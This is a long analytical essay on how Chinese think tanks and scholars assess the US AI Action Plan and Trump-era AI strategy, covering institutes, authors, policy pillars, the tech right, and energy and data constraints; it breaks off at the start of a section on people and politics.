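# How Chinese Think Tanks Assess American AI Race Strategy

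## Who writes these assessments, and which American policies do they assess?

In recent years the United States has come to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a race against China. In July 2025 the White House titled its main AI policy document "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". A fairly small circle of Chinese researchers studies American AI policy for a living. They read the orders, reports and speeches from Washington, explain American aims to Chinese readers, judge how likely the United States is to achieve them, and suggest how Beijing should respond. They write mostly in Chinese, and only part of their work reaches English readers.

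Nearly all Chinese think tank analysts work inside the state, whereas a typical American think tank is a private nonprofit. Some work at institutes that belong to a ministry and others at public universities, where a Party committee sits above the administration. They are outside observers of policy and also, to some degree, government staff. That does not make their work propaganda, and a good deal of it is careful. But when reading any of it, it helps to know first who employs the author and which readers the author had in mind.

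### The institutes

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), in Beijing, has the closest ties to the intelligence services. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, describes CICIR as a top think tank that operates under the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence agency, and significantly influences how state and Party leaders think about foreign policy.

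The evidence for CICIR's link to the ministry is strong but mostly indirect. Much of it appears in *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by the Open Source Center, a US government office that monitored foreign media. The profile found that Chinese media rarely mentioned the connection, though in 2009 a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry. It also cites the American scholar David Shambaugh, who wrote in 2002 that the ministry paid most of CICIR's bills and that CICIR's main customer was the Communist Party's top foreign policy body. According to Hong Kong newspapers, Geng Huichang, who became minister of state security in 2007, had run CICIR in the early 1990s. These accounts are old, and some of the Hong Kong magazines cited in the profile were sensationalist, but nobody seems to dispute the basic affiliation.

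On its website CICIR described its work more blandly, saying that it submitted research to "relevant government departments", took government commissions, published journals, received foreign scholars and taught graduate students. In 2011 it had 380 staff, 150 of them research fellows or associate fellows. America was its main subject. The Open Source Center found that 53 percent of the foreign affairs articles in CICIR's Chinese journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, from June 2009 to December 2010 dealt with the United States, as did 60 percent of those in the English edition. The English edition began in 1986 and appears six times a year. Its entry in a Chinese journal directory, 万维书刊网's *现代国际关系(英文版)*, lists its readers as people in the Party, government, military, universities and business.

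The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) belongs to Tsinghua University in Beijing, which founded it in November 2018. CISS's website lists the university's deputy Party secretary as chair of the center's management committee. The center's *Support Us* page, written for potential donors, describes it as running "primarily with social donations", which means gifts from private people and companies. CISS also does commissioned work, and a closing note in its June 2026 report on AI names the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance as clients. The center states that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors".

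That June 2026 report is available in English, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, and in Chinese, by 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026), *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Its first two authors are Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, and Sun Chenghao, a fellow there. CISS is particularly strong in its foreign contacts. Since October 2019 it has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington, in which the participants are scholars and former officials with no authority to negotiate. The two sides had met 14 times by mid-2026. CISS also holds talks with European experts. Its *Research* page lists reports on how terrorists might misuse AI and on what "loss of control" over an AI system means in Chinese usage.

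Engineers and industry specialists, rather than diplomatic experts, staff much of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. DigiChina, a Stanford-based project, describes it in its *Knowledge Base* (2018) as an organization that tests 5G equipment, helps set technical standards and contributes to laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. CAICT is the only institute in this group that can put a number on its role in drafting policy. In its brochure *产品服务导册* (2021), it reports that since 2013 it had taken the lead in supporting the drafting of 112 ministry documents and 17 national ones, nine issued by the State Council (China's cabinet) and eight by the general offices of the Party and the State Council. The brochure is advertising, and "supporting the drafting" may cover anything from writing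 a text to supplying its statistics. CAICT also publishes white papers and yearly surveys on the state of the AI industry, such as *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026).

Four more universities matter here. Like Tsinghua, they come under the Ministry of Education.

Cai Cuihong is deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai and a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies. Cai's group writes for Chinese scholars and publishes English versions of some of its work. Cai and Wang Yibo, a research assistant at the governance center, wrote *From Technology to Power* (2026), one of the fuller academic studies of the AI strategy of Trump's second term.

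Lu Chuanying is a professor and vice dean in the school of politics and international relations at Tongji University, also in Shanghai. Lu also wrote the chapter on artificial general intelligence in the CISS report, which shows how much these circles overlap. The relevant scholar at Renmin University in Beijing is Di Dongsheng, who studies international political economy.

Several groups at Peking University have an interest in the subject. Qi Haotian, deputy director of its Center for International Security and Peace Studies, wrote the military chapter of the CISS report. The university's Institute of International and Strategic Studies dates from 2013, according to the directory On Think Tanks, and has had close ties to officials. In an older annual report, the institute listed among its council members a serving vice foreign minister and a deputy director of the Party's central foreign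 affairs office, along with generals, an admiral and company chairmen. A third body, iGCU, announced a roundtable of Chinese and American scholars on AI safety governance in October 2026.

People move between these institutions. Da Wei, who now directs CISS, previously headed the Institute of American Studies at CICIR and was an assistant president of the University of International Relations. His career is a reason for caution in treating CISS's work as the views of academics and CICIR's as the views of the security services.

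### What they write, and for whom

The same analyst may write about the same American document for a journal, a general audience, foreign readers and officials, and the results differ.

Journal articles are the most thorough form of assessment. Cai and Wang compare the AI strategies of Obama, Trump's first term and Biden before they turn to the present. In the Chinese text, *从技术到权力* (蔡 and 王, 2026), they also sort the earlier Chinese research. One scholar had analyzed the wording of American documents and found the strategy more confrontational and less concerned with governance. Another studied the "tech right", the investors and founders whom Chinese analysts credit with shaping Trump's AI policy, and a third looked at national security. Readers of such an article learn how Chinese scholars argue with one another, what evidence they accept and where they agree. However, policies change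 between submission and print, and this article came out in April 2026. Journals of this kind also rarely publish open criticism of Beijing's own choices. Their advice to China tends to be brief and general. Cai and Wang, for example, call for a balance between technological autonomy and international cooperation.

Commentary on WeChat, the messaging app most Chinese people use, appears much faster. Institutions run public accounts there (CICIR has one under its own name) and can post a short piece within days of an American announcement. These posts are good evidence of an institute's first reaction and of what it is willing to publish widely under its name. They rarely have footnotes, so it can be hard to tell whether the author read the American text or a news story about it.

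A CAICT survey is an institutional product and a fair guide to how the industry ministry's researchers see the field, whereas the CISS report is a set of five signed essays. Sun's essay correctly dates the statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that humans must control nuclear weapons to November 2024, but Qi's essay in the Chinese edition gives December. This small discrepancy suggests that nobody edited the essays into a single position, and it would be a mistake to quote one of them as the view of the center, let alone of the government.

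Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president and deputy Party secretary, wrote about the AI competition for *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. Yu's article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), begins with Xi's instructions on AI and the two Politburo study sessions that Xi chaired on the subject. It then turns to the technology and finds that leading Chinese firms can often catch up on key techniques within one or two generations of models. DigiChina's researchers noted as early as 2018 that articles by CAICT's leaders give the ministry's view. The *Qiushi* article shows what officials across the country are supposed to think, but an article of this kind won't reveal whether Yu has private doubts.

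Interviews can be revealing because the questions come from someone else. In August 2026 the Shanghai news site Guancha interviewed Cai for *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* and asked whether American restrictions might make China's AI industry stronger, a popular idea in China. Cai did not endorse the idea, answering that pressure might push China to improve, but not automatically, and that the gap could become harder to close if China responded with duplicated projects and low-grade substitutes.

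The analysts write English op-eds for foreign readers. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao 2025) explained the Action Plan a few weeks after it appeared. In 2024, Xiao and Sun each co-wrote pieces for China-US Focus, a website aimed at readers abroad, arguing for more dialogue. These articles are the easiest to find and probably the most quoted in the West. They are reliable evidence of what the analysts want Americans to hear, but much weaker evidence of what they tell Beijing. CISS is open about the purpose and asks on its donor page for help to "amplify China's voice".

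The CISS report makes the same argument in its Chinese and English editions, though the message differs a little. In Sun's chapter, the English has somewhat more diplomatic padding and sets somewhat lower expectations. The Chinese text says that talks in Geneva in May 2024 formally brought AI into government dialogue, and the English adds that they were "a cautious but meaningful step". The Chinese says joint projects will help improve relations, while the English predicts a "modest improvement".

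Think tank analysts also write internal memos, which outsiders normally never see. According to the Bush China Foundation's *Da Wei* profile, Da has written "hundreds of policy papers for the Chinese government" and dozens of academic papers. If that ratio is typical, the published record is the smaller part of what these analysts produce. Cheng Ming, a Hong Kong magazine hostile to Beijing, claimed in the 1990s that CICIR compiled two bulletins for officials only, one every ten days and the other every three or four days. The Open Source Center repeated the claim with a warning about the magazine's reliability.

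Internal memos occasionally leak. Lee (2020), in *China's think tanks*, recounts a May 2020 *South China Morning Post* story on an internal CICIR report. The report warned that Beijing faced a rising wave of hostility after the coronavirus outbreak, and that relations with the United States could tip into confrontation. This was blunter than most of what Chinese institutes were publishing at the time. One leak is not enough to establish that private advice is always more pessimistic than public assessments, but it is a reason not to treat the two as interchangeable. A later section considers whether ministries act on either.

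### The American policies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that comes up in nearly all of these documents, means an AI able to match people across most kinds of mental work. In the chapter for 肖 and colleagues, Lu contrasts it with "weak" AI built for a single task and stresses the ability to learn, reason and adapt across fields. Chinese analysts write about an American race to AGI, but Lu observes that China's own strategy documents do not explicitly use the term.

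An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers need thousands of them to train a large model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using data, and thousands more to run it for customers. This capacity is called compute. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips, so Washington can withhold them from other countries.

American export controls require companies to get a government license to sell certain goods or technology abroad. Cai gives a short history of them in an interview. The first Trump administration mostly targeted particular firms, for example by placing the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling controlled items to listed foreign organizations without a license. In 2022 the Biden administration began restricting whole categories of goods, namely advanced chips and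 the equipment for making them. In 2024 it added more equipment, software tools and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Washington also applies the controls to some foreign products that depend on American technology.

Open-weight models are AI models whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone may download and run. A company using one can keep its data on its own machines and pays the developer no per-query fee. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available through AGORA, says such models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. This also interests Chinese readers, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

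The policies that the analysts discuss most are these, in date order:

- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government program to reach AGI first, on the model of the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.
- 21 January 2025: OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House, a private venture that planned to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers over four years.
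- 23 January 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which revoked several Biden-era AI directives and called for a national strategy.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era limit on AI chip sales worldwide, before it took effect.
- 23 July 2025: The White House published the AI Action Plan, and Trump signed three executive orders with it, on the AI models that federal agencies may buy, on faster permits for data centers, and on exports.
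- November 2025: Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which puts advanced AI models to work in the government's scientific research.
- December 2025: The State Department launched Pax Silica, a grouping of partner countries meant to secure the supply chain behind AI, from minerals to chips.
- 2026: The American AI Exports Program, which the July 2025 order on exports had created, moved into its next phase, and Cai and Wang count it among the policies that made Trump's strategy clear that year.

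The last item is a program that Trump told the Commerce Department in July 2025 to set up within 90 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Industry groups would then propose packages covering the full AI stack, meaning everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centers to models, applications and standards. The government would support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Chinese authors writing in 2025 are therefore discussing a plan, while those writing in 2026 are discussing something closer to a working program.

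These analysts sometimes get dates and counts wrong. Lu refers to four executive orders in July 2025, counting the Action Plan as the first. The plan was a policy document, and there were three orders, as Xiao correctly wrote in September 2025. Lu also describes Stargate as the means of carrying out a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, but Biden signed that order a week before the companies announced Stargate, and Trump revoked the order in July. The first error is harmless. The second treats the policies of two administrations as one continuous plan, which is relevant to judging how well Chinese analysts understand the 2025 change in American policy.

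## What do Chinese analysts think the AI Action Plan is for?

The White House wrote in the Plan's introduction that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, compared the moment to Kennedy's declaration of the space race, as Bailey reported in *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

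Chinese analysts mostly accept that the AI Action Plan's stated goal is what Washington wants. They disagree about why Washington wants it and whether Biden wanted anything different. The answer matters in Beijing because the goal will outlast Trump if both parties share it, but may not if it comes from his circle or character.

### The three pillars

The Plan is 28 pages long and contains more than 90 actions for federal agencies, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The White House grouped them into three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

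The innovation pillar is largely about removing rules. Trump had already revoked Biden's main AI order. The White House told agencies to look for other rules that slow AI down, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funding, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden. It also told the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Agencies may buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

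Much of the same pillar isn't about deregulation. The White House wants more American open-weight models, more training for workers, and tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. It also wants hospitals, farms and the armed forces to adopt AI faster, because it thinks slow adoption by large organizations holds the country back more than any shortage of good models.

The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, chip factories and the electricity to run them, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The third pillar covers selling American AI abroad and limiting what rivals can get.

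### Xiao Qian: the old goal by new means

Xiao, of CISS, wrote in September 2025 that the Trump administration has the same AI goals as the Biden administration and has changed only the methods. Both regard AI as a key technology for national security and the economy, and both intend to keep the American lead.

The first aim is deregulation. Xiao sees a shift to "permissionless innovation", under which companies may launch a technology without prior approval and regulators deal with any harm afterwards. Xiao also reads the instruction on discretionary money as a penalty for states with strict AI laws. This is somewhat stronger than the Plan's wording, since the White House added that it would not interfere with "prudent" state laws. But Vivek Chilukuri read the instruction in much the same way in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a line-by-line discussion by researchers at the Center for a New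 American Security in Washington. Congress had just removed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, and Chilukuri thought the administration was using federal money to get a similar effect.

Later events proved them both right. In December 2025, as Cai and Wang recount, Trump ordered the Justice Department to review state AI laws and allowed the Commerce Department to suspend funding to states whose laws fell short. In March 2026 the White House proposed a single federal standard, under which states would not regulate AI development at all. *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026) reports that Sacks called the proposal a response to a "patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". None of this seems to have deterred state legislators, who introduced 1,561 AI bills in 45 states in the first three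 months of 2026, more than in all of 2024.

The second new method Xiao identifies is building data centers quickly, with Stargate as the main example. Xiao presents Stargate as the administration's own program, which "secured" $500 billion from private companies. Cai and Wang more carefully note that technology companies are the main actors. They still regard Stargate as a model of the new relationship between state and business, in which the companies put up the money and the government supplies quick land permits, energy, diplomatic support and political protection. They call this joint investment with shared risk, which does not follow from their own description, since the money comes from the companies.

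A $500 billion private plan is weaker evidence of American resolve than a state program of that size would be, because it reflects what investors expect to earn and they can scale it back if the returns disappoint. The same is true of the other pledges that Xiao lists, such as Meta's $65 billion for 2025. Trump himself contributed mostly by easing permits and trying to expand the power supply. He signed an order in May 2025 that aims to quadruple American nuclear output in 25 years, and another in July to speed up permits for data centers, including on polluted industrial land. In April 2026 he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president steer industry, to support energy projects.

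The third method is making chips at home. Xiao cites Trump's August 2025 announcement of a 100 percent tariff on imported chips, and pledges by Texas Instruments ($60 billion) and GlobalFoundries ($16 billion) to expand their American factories. The contrast with Biden is weakest here, because both presidents wanted chip factories in the United States. Biden signed a law in 2022 that set aside $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry. Trump relies more on tariffs, though his 2025 budget law also raised the tax credit for chip companies from 25 to 35 percent.

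### The tech right

Xiao attributes the change in methods to the tech right, a Silicon Valley movement whose members, as Xiao describes them, favor free markets, deregulation and libertarian social views, and dislike what they call "woke culture". Several took government posts. Michael Kratsios, from Scale AI, became head of the White House science office, and Sacks played a central part in drafting both the executive orders and the Plan. Peter Thiel, a founder of the data company Palantir, argued from outside government for military AI and technology exports.

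Xiao's evidence is these appointments and a resemblance between the Plan and the movement's ideas. The evidence of access is good. The White House launched the Plan at an event co-hosted by the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-presents.

Other Chinese scholars attribute even more influence to the tech right. In *Rise of "Silicon Valley Right" Reshaping Tech Landscape*, Zhang Monan (2026) of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges in Beijing describes a "tech-political complex" in which technology investors gain a hold on federal power and the government gains money and technology. Zhang credits the movement with deregulation, the military's use of commercial AI, and the technological blockade of China. Zhang also sees a contradiction in the movement, because people who oppose government intervention at home are asking the state to run a blockade abroad. Cai and Li (2025), in *The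 Tech Right and the Transformation of U.S. Technology Security Strategy*, argue that the movement is influential because one policy currently serves both financiers, who want markets and weak regulation, and security officials, who want technological superiority.

These accounts make the movement look more united than it is. Sacks publicly defended the decision in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's description of the tech right as the blockade's staunchest supporter. Other factions on the American right also want to influence AI policy. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, called the struggle over it "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" in The Daily Signal's *Inside the ‘Most Controversial Issue’ in Trump Administration* (2026).

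A simpler explanation for much of the Plan is that large companies generally like light regulation and quick building permits, whatever their politics. The government received 10,068 public comments while preparing the Plan, including submissions from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The tech right better explains the parts that bring these companies little profit, such as the rule about ideological bias.

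Zhang warned in April 2026 that a Democratic Congress would probably push for stricter regulation and new antitrust investigations. Democrats won both houses that November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. But most of the policy that Xiao describes rests on presidential orders, and Trump can veto any bill that would reverse them.

### Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue: three logics that conflict

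Lu Chuanying of Tongji University and Cai Yue, a doctoral student there (not Fudan's Cai Cuihong), wrote a longer assessment, *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025). They submitted it two weeks before the Plan came out and revised it in September, so it explains Trump's AI policy in general and uses the Plan as further evidence.

Unlike Xiao, they give financial pressure as much weight as the tech right in explaining deregulation. Companies have invested enormous sums in generative AI without a clear path to profit, and regulating too early might stifle the progress that the American lead depends on. If that is the reason, the government would probably tighten its loose rules as the technology matures.

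Chinese analysts find three logics in the AI Action Plan. The market logic is to loosen rules, offer tax credits, and use government orders to give new products their first customer. The economic nationalist logic is to build a domestic supply chain and to subsidize companies on condition that they move production and research to the United States. The geopolitical logic is to treat computing power and data as strategic assets and deny them to rivals. The three support one another up to a point, but they also conflict, because markets depend on openness, nationalism on protection, and security on control.

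The administration needs foreign AI researchers, for example, but has tightened visas. By the figures that Lu and Cai use, about 70 percent of AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, and about 38 percent of those have a Chinese background. Science funding shows a similar conflict. *国家安全导向下的科研治理转型* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trump's 2026 budget proposal would cut the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic AI research, by 55 percent. Lu and Cai also note that the administration's rhetoric goes further than its formal policy. While Vice President Vance was mocking excessive worry about safety, the White House budget office issued two memos that kept some risk management for the government's own use of AI.

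Chilukuri, writing from the American side, noticed a related problem in the Plan. Washington proclaims its "dominance" while asking allies to build on American technology, and some of them already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

The dates of Lu and Cai's evidence weaken their argument. The domestic-content rule they cite for the nationalist logic is from February 2024. For the geopolitical logic, they cite a military command plan that the Pentagon announced in March 2022, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, and a Justice Department data rule from 8 January 2025. All of these date from Biden's presidency. The three logics may well conflict, but this evidence suggests that they already did before Trump returned to office.

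Lu and Cai say the aim of American AI policy has moved from "continuing to lead" (继续领先) to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距). While American models were a generation ahead, Washington only had to maintain its lead. Then DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen came close to the best American models, and by Lu and Cai's figures, DeepSeek did so with a twentieth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. In their view, because a small lead can vanish, Washington now wants to keep China from closing the remaining gap by restricting chips, cloud computing, model weights and the movement of researchers.

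This is an inference from the tools, and the official language fits either reading. In the order that commissioned the Plan, Trump asked for a way to "sustain and enhance" American dominance (quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). If the aim did change, it probably changed before Trump's second term. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In early 2025, Cai Cuihong of Fudan and Wang Biye wrote in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* that Washington was trying to widen the technology gap, and that the core of its strategy toward China had survived changes of party since 2017.

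### Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo: from technology to power

Chinese scholars had already described what changed in Trump's AI policy. Pan Yuxiang examined the wording of the documents, and Wang Peng described the change as deregulation and a turn to the market. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo consider these findings useful and set out to explain what drives the change.

They argue that a "technology logic" governed American policy under Obama, in Trump's first term and under Biden. Officials saw AI as a tool for national development, debated how much to promote and regulate it, and treated companies as both innovators to support and risks to control. In Trump's second term, a "power logic" has taken over. He has kept the technical goal of leading the world, but AI now has three further meanings for him.

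First, AI is a part of national power and an indicator of it, like GDP and military spending. Second, it displays Trump's power. He revoked Biden's AI order in his first week, later had the AI Diffusion Rule rescinded, and appoints officials for their loyalty. Cai and Wang consider his demand for "unbiased" AI a conservative ideology in itself. Third, AI is a goal that other policies serve. The administration wants the entire chain of production at home and an American-led system abroad on which other countries depend. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, Kenton Thibaut, an American China specialist, also identified an effort in the Plan to create dependence on American products.

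Cai and Wang cover more of the domestic program than the other authors do. They count schools and job training among the foundations of AI power, and cite an April 2025 order on AI education for children, a scheme to recruit 1,000 early-career specialists into the federal government, and AI-Ready America, a 2026 program that pays up to $1 million a year to a coordination center in each state. They say Trump treats education as a component of power, whereas earlier presidents treated it as a support for technology. Sam Howell of CNAS explains the change more simply. Biden's programs mainly trained people to build models and run chip factories, while Trump's mainly train people to use AI, which makes sense now that so many people can use it.

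The claim about personal power is the most original and the hardest to prove. New presidents routinely revoke orders issued by a predecessor from the other party, so Trump's doing so is weak evidence of how he sees AI. The claim does fit with Cai's other work. Cai and Yu's *以心观政* (2026) explains Trump's China policy partly through his perceptions and emotions, which aides and agencies then turn into trade and technology wars.

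Cai and Wang's best evidence is the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defense contractors from using its technology in related projects. Cai and Wang conclude that Trump took the refusal as a challenge to his power. Their second case is Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic introduced in April 2026 that could find software flaws and chain them into a complete attack with little human guidance. *The New York Times* reported on 4 May that the administration, until then hostile to regulation, was considering a government review of new models. Cai and Wang infer from the two cases that Trump frees companies when their technology adds to his power and restrains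 them when it threatens his power.

That rule can explain almost anything, since both loosening and tightening count as signs of the same motive. The Mythos case also has an ordinary explanation, because any government would want an early look at a model that is good at breaking into computers. The supply chain label is much stronger evidence, because Washington had designed such measures mainly for foreign or hostile suppliers but used this one on an American company over the terms of a contract.

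### What happened in June 2026

All three papers were finished before June 2026, when Washington made three important decisions on AI in eleven days. A team at Cai Cuihong's center at Fudan analyzed those decisions in CGAIG's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

On 2 June Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had longer and stricter reviews, and the Fudan team believes the final version reflects the preferences of people like Sacks, who did not want safety checks to turn into an approval process. This outcome fits Xiao's account. It is harder to reconcile with Cai and Wang's, since a president bent on controlling the companies could have made the review compulsory.

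A 5 June memorandum on AI in national security requires contracts to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or substantially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations connected the clause to the Anthropic dispute. Cai and Wang look right on this point. Xiao's article would not lead a reader to expect the clause, because it describes an ever closer partnership between government and the technology industry.

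On 12 June the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, under export controls that applied to everyone abroad and to foreigners inside the United States. Officials feared that military or intelligence users in China and Russia would obtain them. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. But the National Security Agency kept using an earlier version of Mythos, and the memorandum of 5 June allows waivers for companies that the government cannot easily do without. *Trump's AI Flip-Flopping Could Be a Gift to China* (Goddard, 2026) notes that by July Politico was reporting that the administration had "meddled" with the release of advanced models. Anthropic made a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, generally available in November.

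The events of that month fit Lu and Cai Yue's account best. Only they had described a government whose aims would conflict and explained why its tolerance for unregulated AI might end as the technology matured. But they don't show how to tell which logic will prevail in a particular case, which a reader in a Chinese ministry would want to know.

The Fudan team's explanation is less personal than Cai and Wang's. In the team's account, Trump first dismantled Biden's rules, then used projects such as the Genesis Mission to steer computing power and data toward national goals, and finally intervened directly in how companies supply AI to the military. The team expects the government to keep regulating industry lightly while intervening strongly in security matters. This account fits the events of June and does not depend on guessing how Trump feels about his own power.

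### How much of it is new?

American analysts are also divided. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) makes the case for continuity. Biden's AI order also encouraged data centers on federal land, and it went further than Trump's Plan in favoring American-made tools for government use. The Plan keeps a Biden-era pilot that gives academics access to computing power, and it promises stricter enforcement of chip controls. The article identifies the approach to risk as the main break with Biden, since Trump dropped the testing and reporting requirements for the largest models, along with the emphasis on clean energy and civil rights.

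Others see a sharper turn. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the Plan a "notable shift" from Biden's safeguards toward the market. WorldECR's *Trump's AI action plan signals shift 'from guardrails to greenlights'* (2025) reports that Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, sees a pivot from caution to acceleration, even at the risk that some capabilities reach China. Janet Egan of CNAS stresses the change from mainly restricting exports under Biden to promoting them under Trump. Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the policy, since safety rules and export promotion changed a great deal while industrial support and chip control enforcement changed much less.

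Xiao is closest to the continuity view. Cai and Wang are furthest from it, although they too say that Trump kept the technical framework of earlier administrations.

The Diplomat's article also makes a comparison that Xiao, Lu, and Cai and Wang all leave out. It finds the Plan rather like China's own AI planning since 2017 in its effort to secure the whole supply chain, its push for adoption in every industry, and its repeated praise of the leader. This is a problem for the power logic in particular. Cai and Wang begin their article by stating as fact that AI has become a core variable in national competitiveness and great-power competition, which is close to the belief they go on to present as Trump's departure from his predecessors. A Chinese official could hold that belief too, and so could the next American president. A successor who held it might drop the display and the talk of "woke"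 AI, but would have little reason to give up the contract terms that stop a company from switching off the military's AI.

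## How strong do they think the American position is?

Nearly all Chinese analysts put the United States ahead in AI, and most think its lead is shrinking. Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security studies, and Fan Xiaoying, a research fellow there, expressed this view in an article on American AI priorities for China-US Focus on 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the White House released the AI Action Plan. They say the competition comes down to "development ability", and that the United States is ahead in this but its advantages "are no longer secure". They think the race has only just begun, so they care less about who leads today than about who can keep leading.

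One sentence in the English text reads, "China feels a pressing need to proactively make up for U.S. weaknesses." The translator probably wrote "China" where the authors meant the United States, since the rest of the passage is about what Washington should fix.

Li and Fan name energy, data and talent as the weak points. Nearly all their evidence comes from Americans, mainly from executives who testified to a Senate committee on 8 May 2025 and from public comments the government collected for the Plan. This makes it hard to dismiss as Chinese wishful thinking, but the executives wanted faster permits, looser copyright law and more visas, so they had reason to make each shortage sound urgent.

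### Energy

Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, warned that expanding AI would take enormous amounts of power. Li and Fan think the American grid can't supply it, because approvals are cumbersome and construction is slow. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested consolidating the federal agencies that approve grid projects.

Lu and Cai of Tongji University cite a forecast that AI data centers will use between 6.7 and 12 percent of American electricity by 2028. The forecast, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covers all data centers, so the share for AI alone would be smaller.

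Xu Qiyuan, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Wang Yaqiang, of the National University of Singapore, write in the Taipei Times (2025) that China's electricity generation gives it a major advantage in powering data centers. China generated 9,456 terawatt-hours in 2023, more than double the 4,178 generated in the United States.

Total generation is probably the wrong thing to compare. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data center, xAI's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Running at full power all year, that equipment would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, or 0.2 percent of what the United States generated in 2023. The country has enough electricity for such a site but, as Li and Fan describe, it is difficult to deliver that much to one place quickly.

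CAICT also treats energy as the main limit on the size of computing clusters. Its researchers expect the power of the world's largest clusters to grow about 4.2-fold a year for three years, after doubling yearly since 2019. They quote Elon Musk's prediction that the United States would run short of electricity by the middle or end of 2026. They also describe companies working around grid limits with new substations, battery storage and power brought in from elsewhere. Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026) describes a joint index by a state information institute and Peking University that calls energy supply a new variable in AI development.

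The analysts were right that electricity supply constrains American companies, but anyone in Beijing who expected it to halt them by now was too optimistic.

### Data

Li and Fan write that executives at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google complained that copyright, privacy and patent law kept them from material they needed for training. The executives wanted access to federal databases, and wanted Washington to press others, such as the European Union, to loosen their copyright rules. Chinese developers seem to face fewer legal limits. CAICT notes that in 2024 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case under which a company does not infringe if it collects data lawfully, uses it reasonably and causes no harm.

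Xu and Wang focus more on the quantity of data. China has more than a billion internet users, and the two estimate that its factories produced 2,435 petabytes of data in 2024, up from 1,812 in 2019. Factory records can help a company run a production line, but they are little use for training a chatbot.

CAICT's findings suggest that both pairs of authors overestimate how much the amount of data matters. Its researchers calculate that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B was trained on about 554 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the much larger Qwen3-Max on only 36. Developers are adding parameters faster than training text, and CAICT expects further progress to depend more on choosing good data and on better training methods. Many developers now also improve a model by letting it attempt tasks and learn from the results, which requires much less human-written text.

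China has data problems too. When CAICT evaluated industry datasets at several large state-owned companies, it found missing details, repetition, formatting errors and material unrelated to the business. Data now looks like the weakest item on Li and Fan's list, and they were probably too pessimistic about the American position on data.

### People and politics

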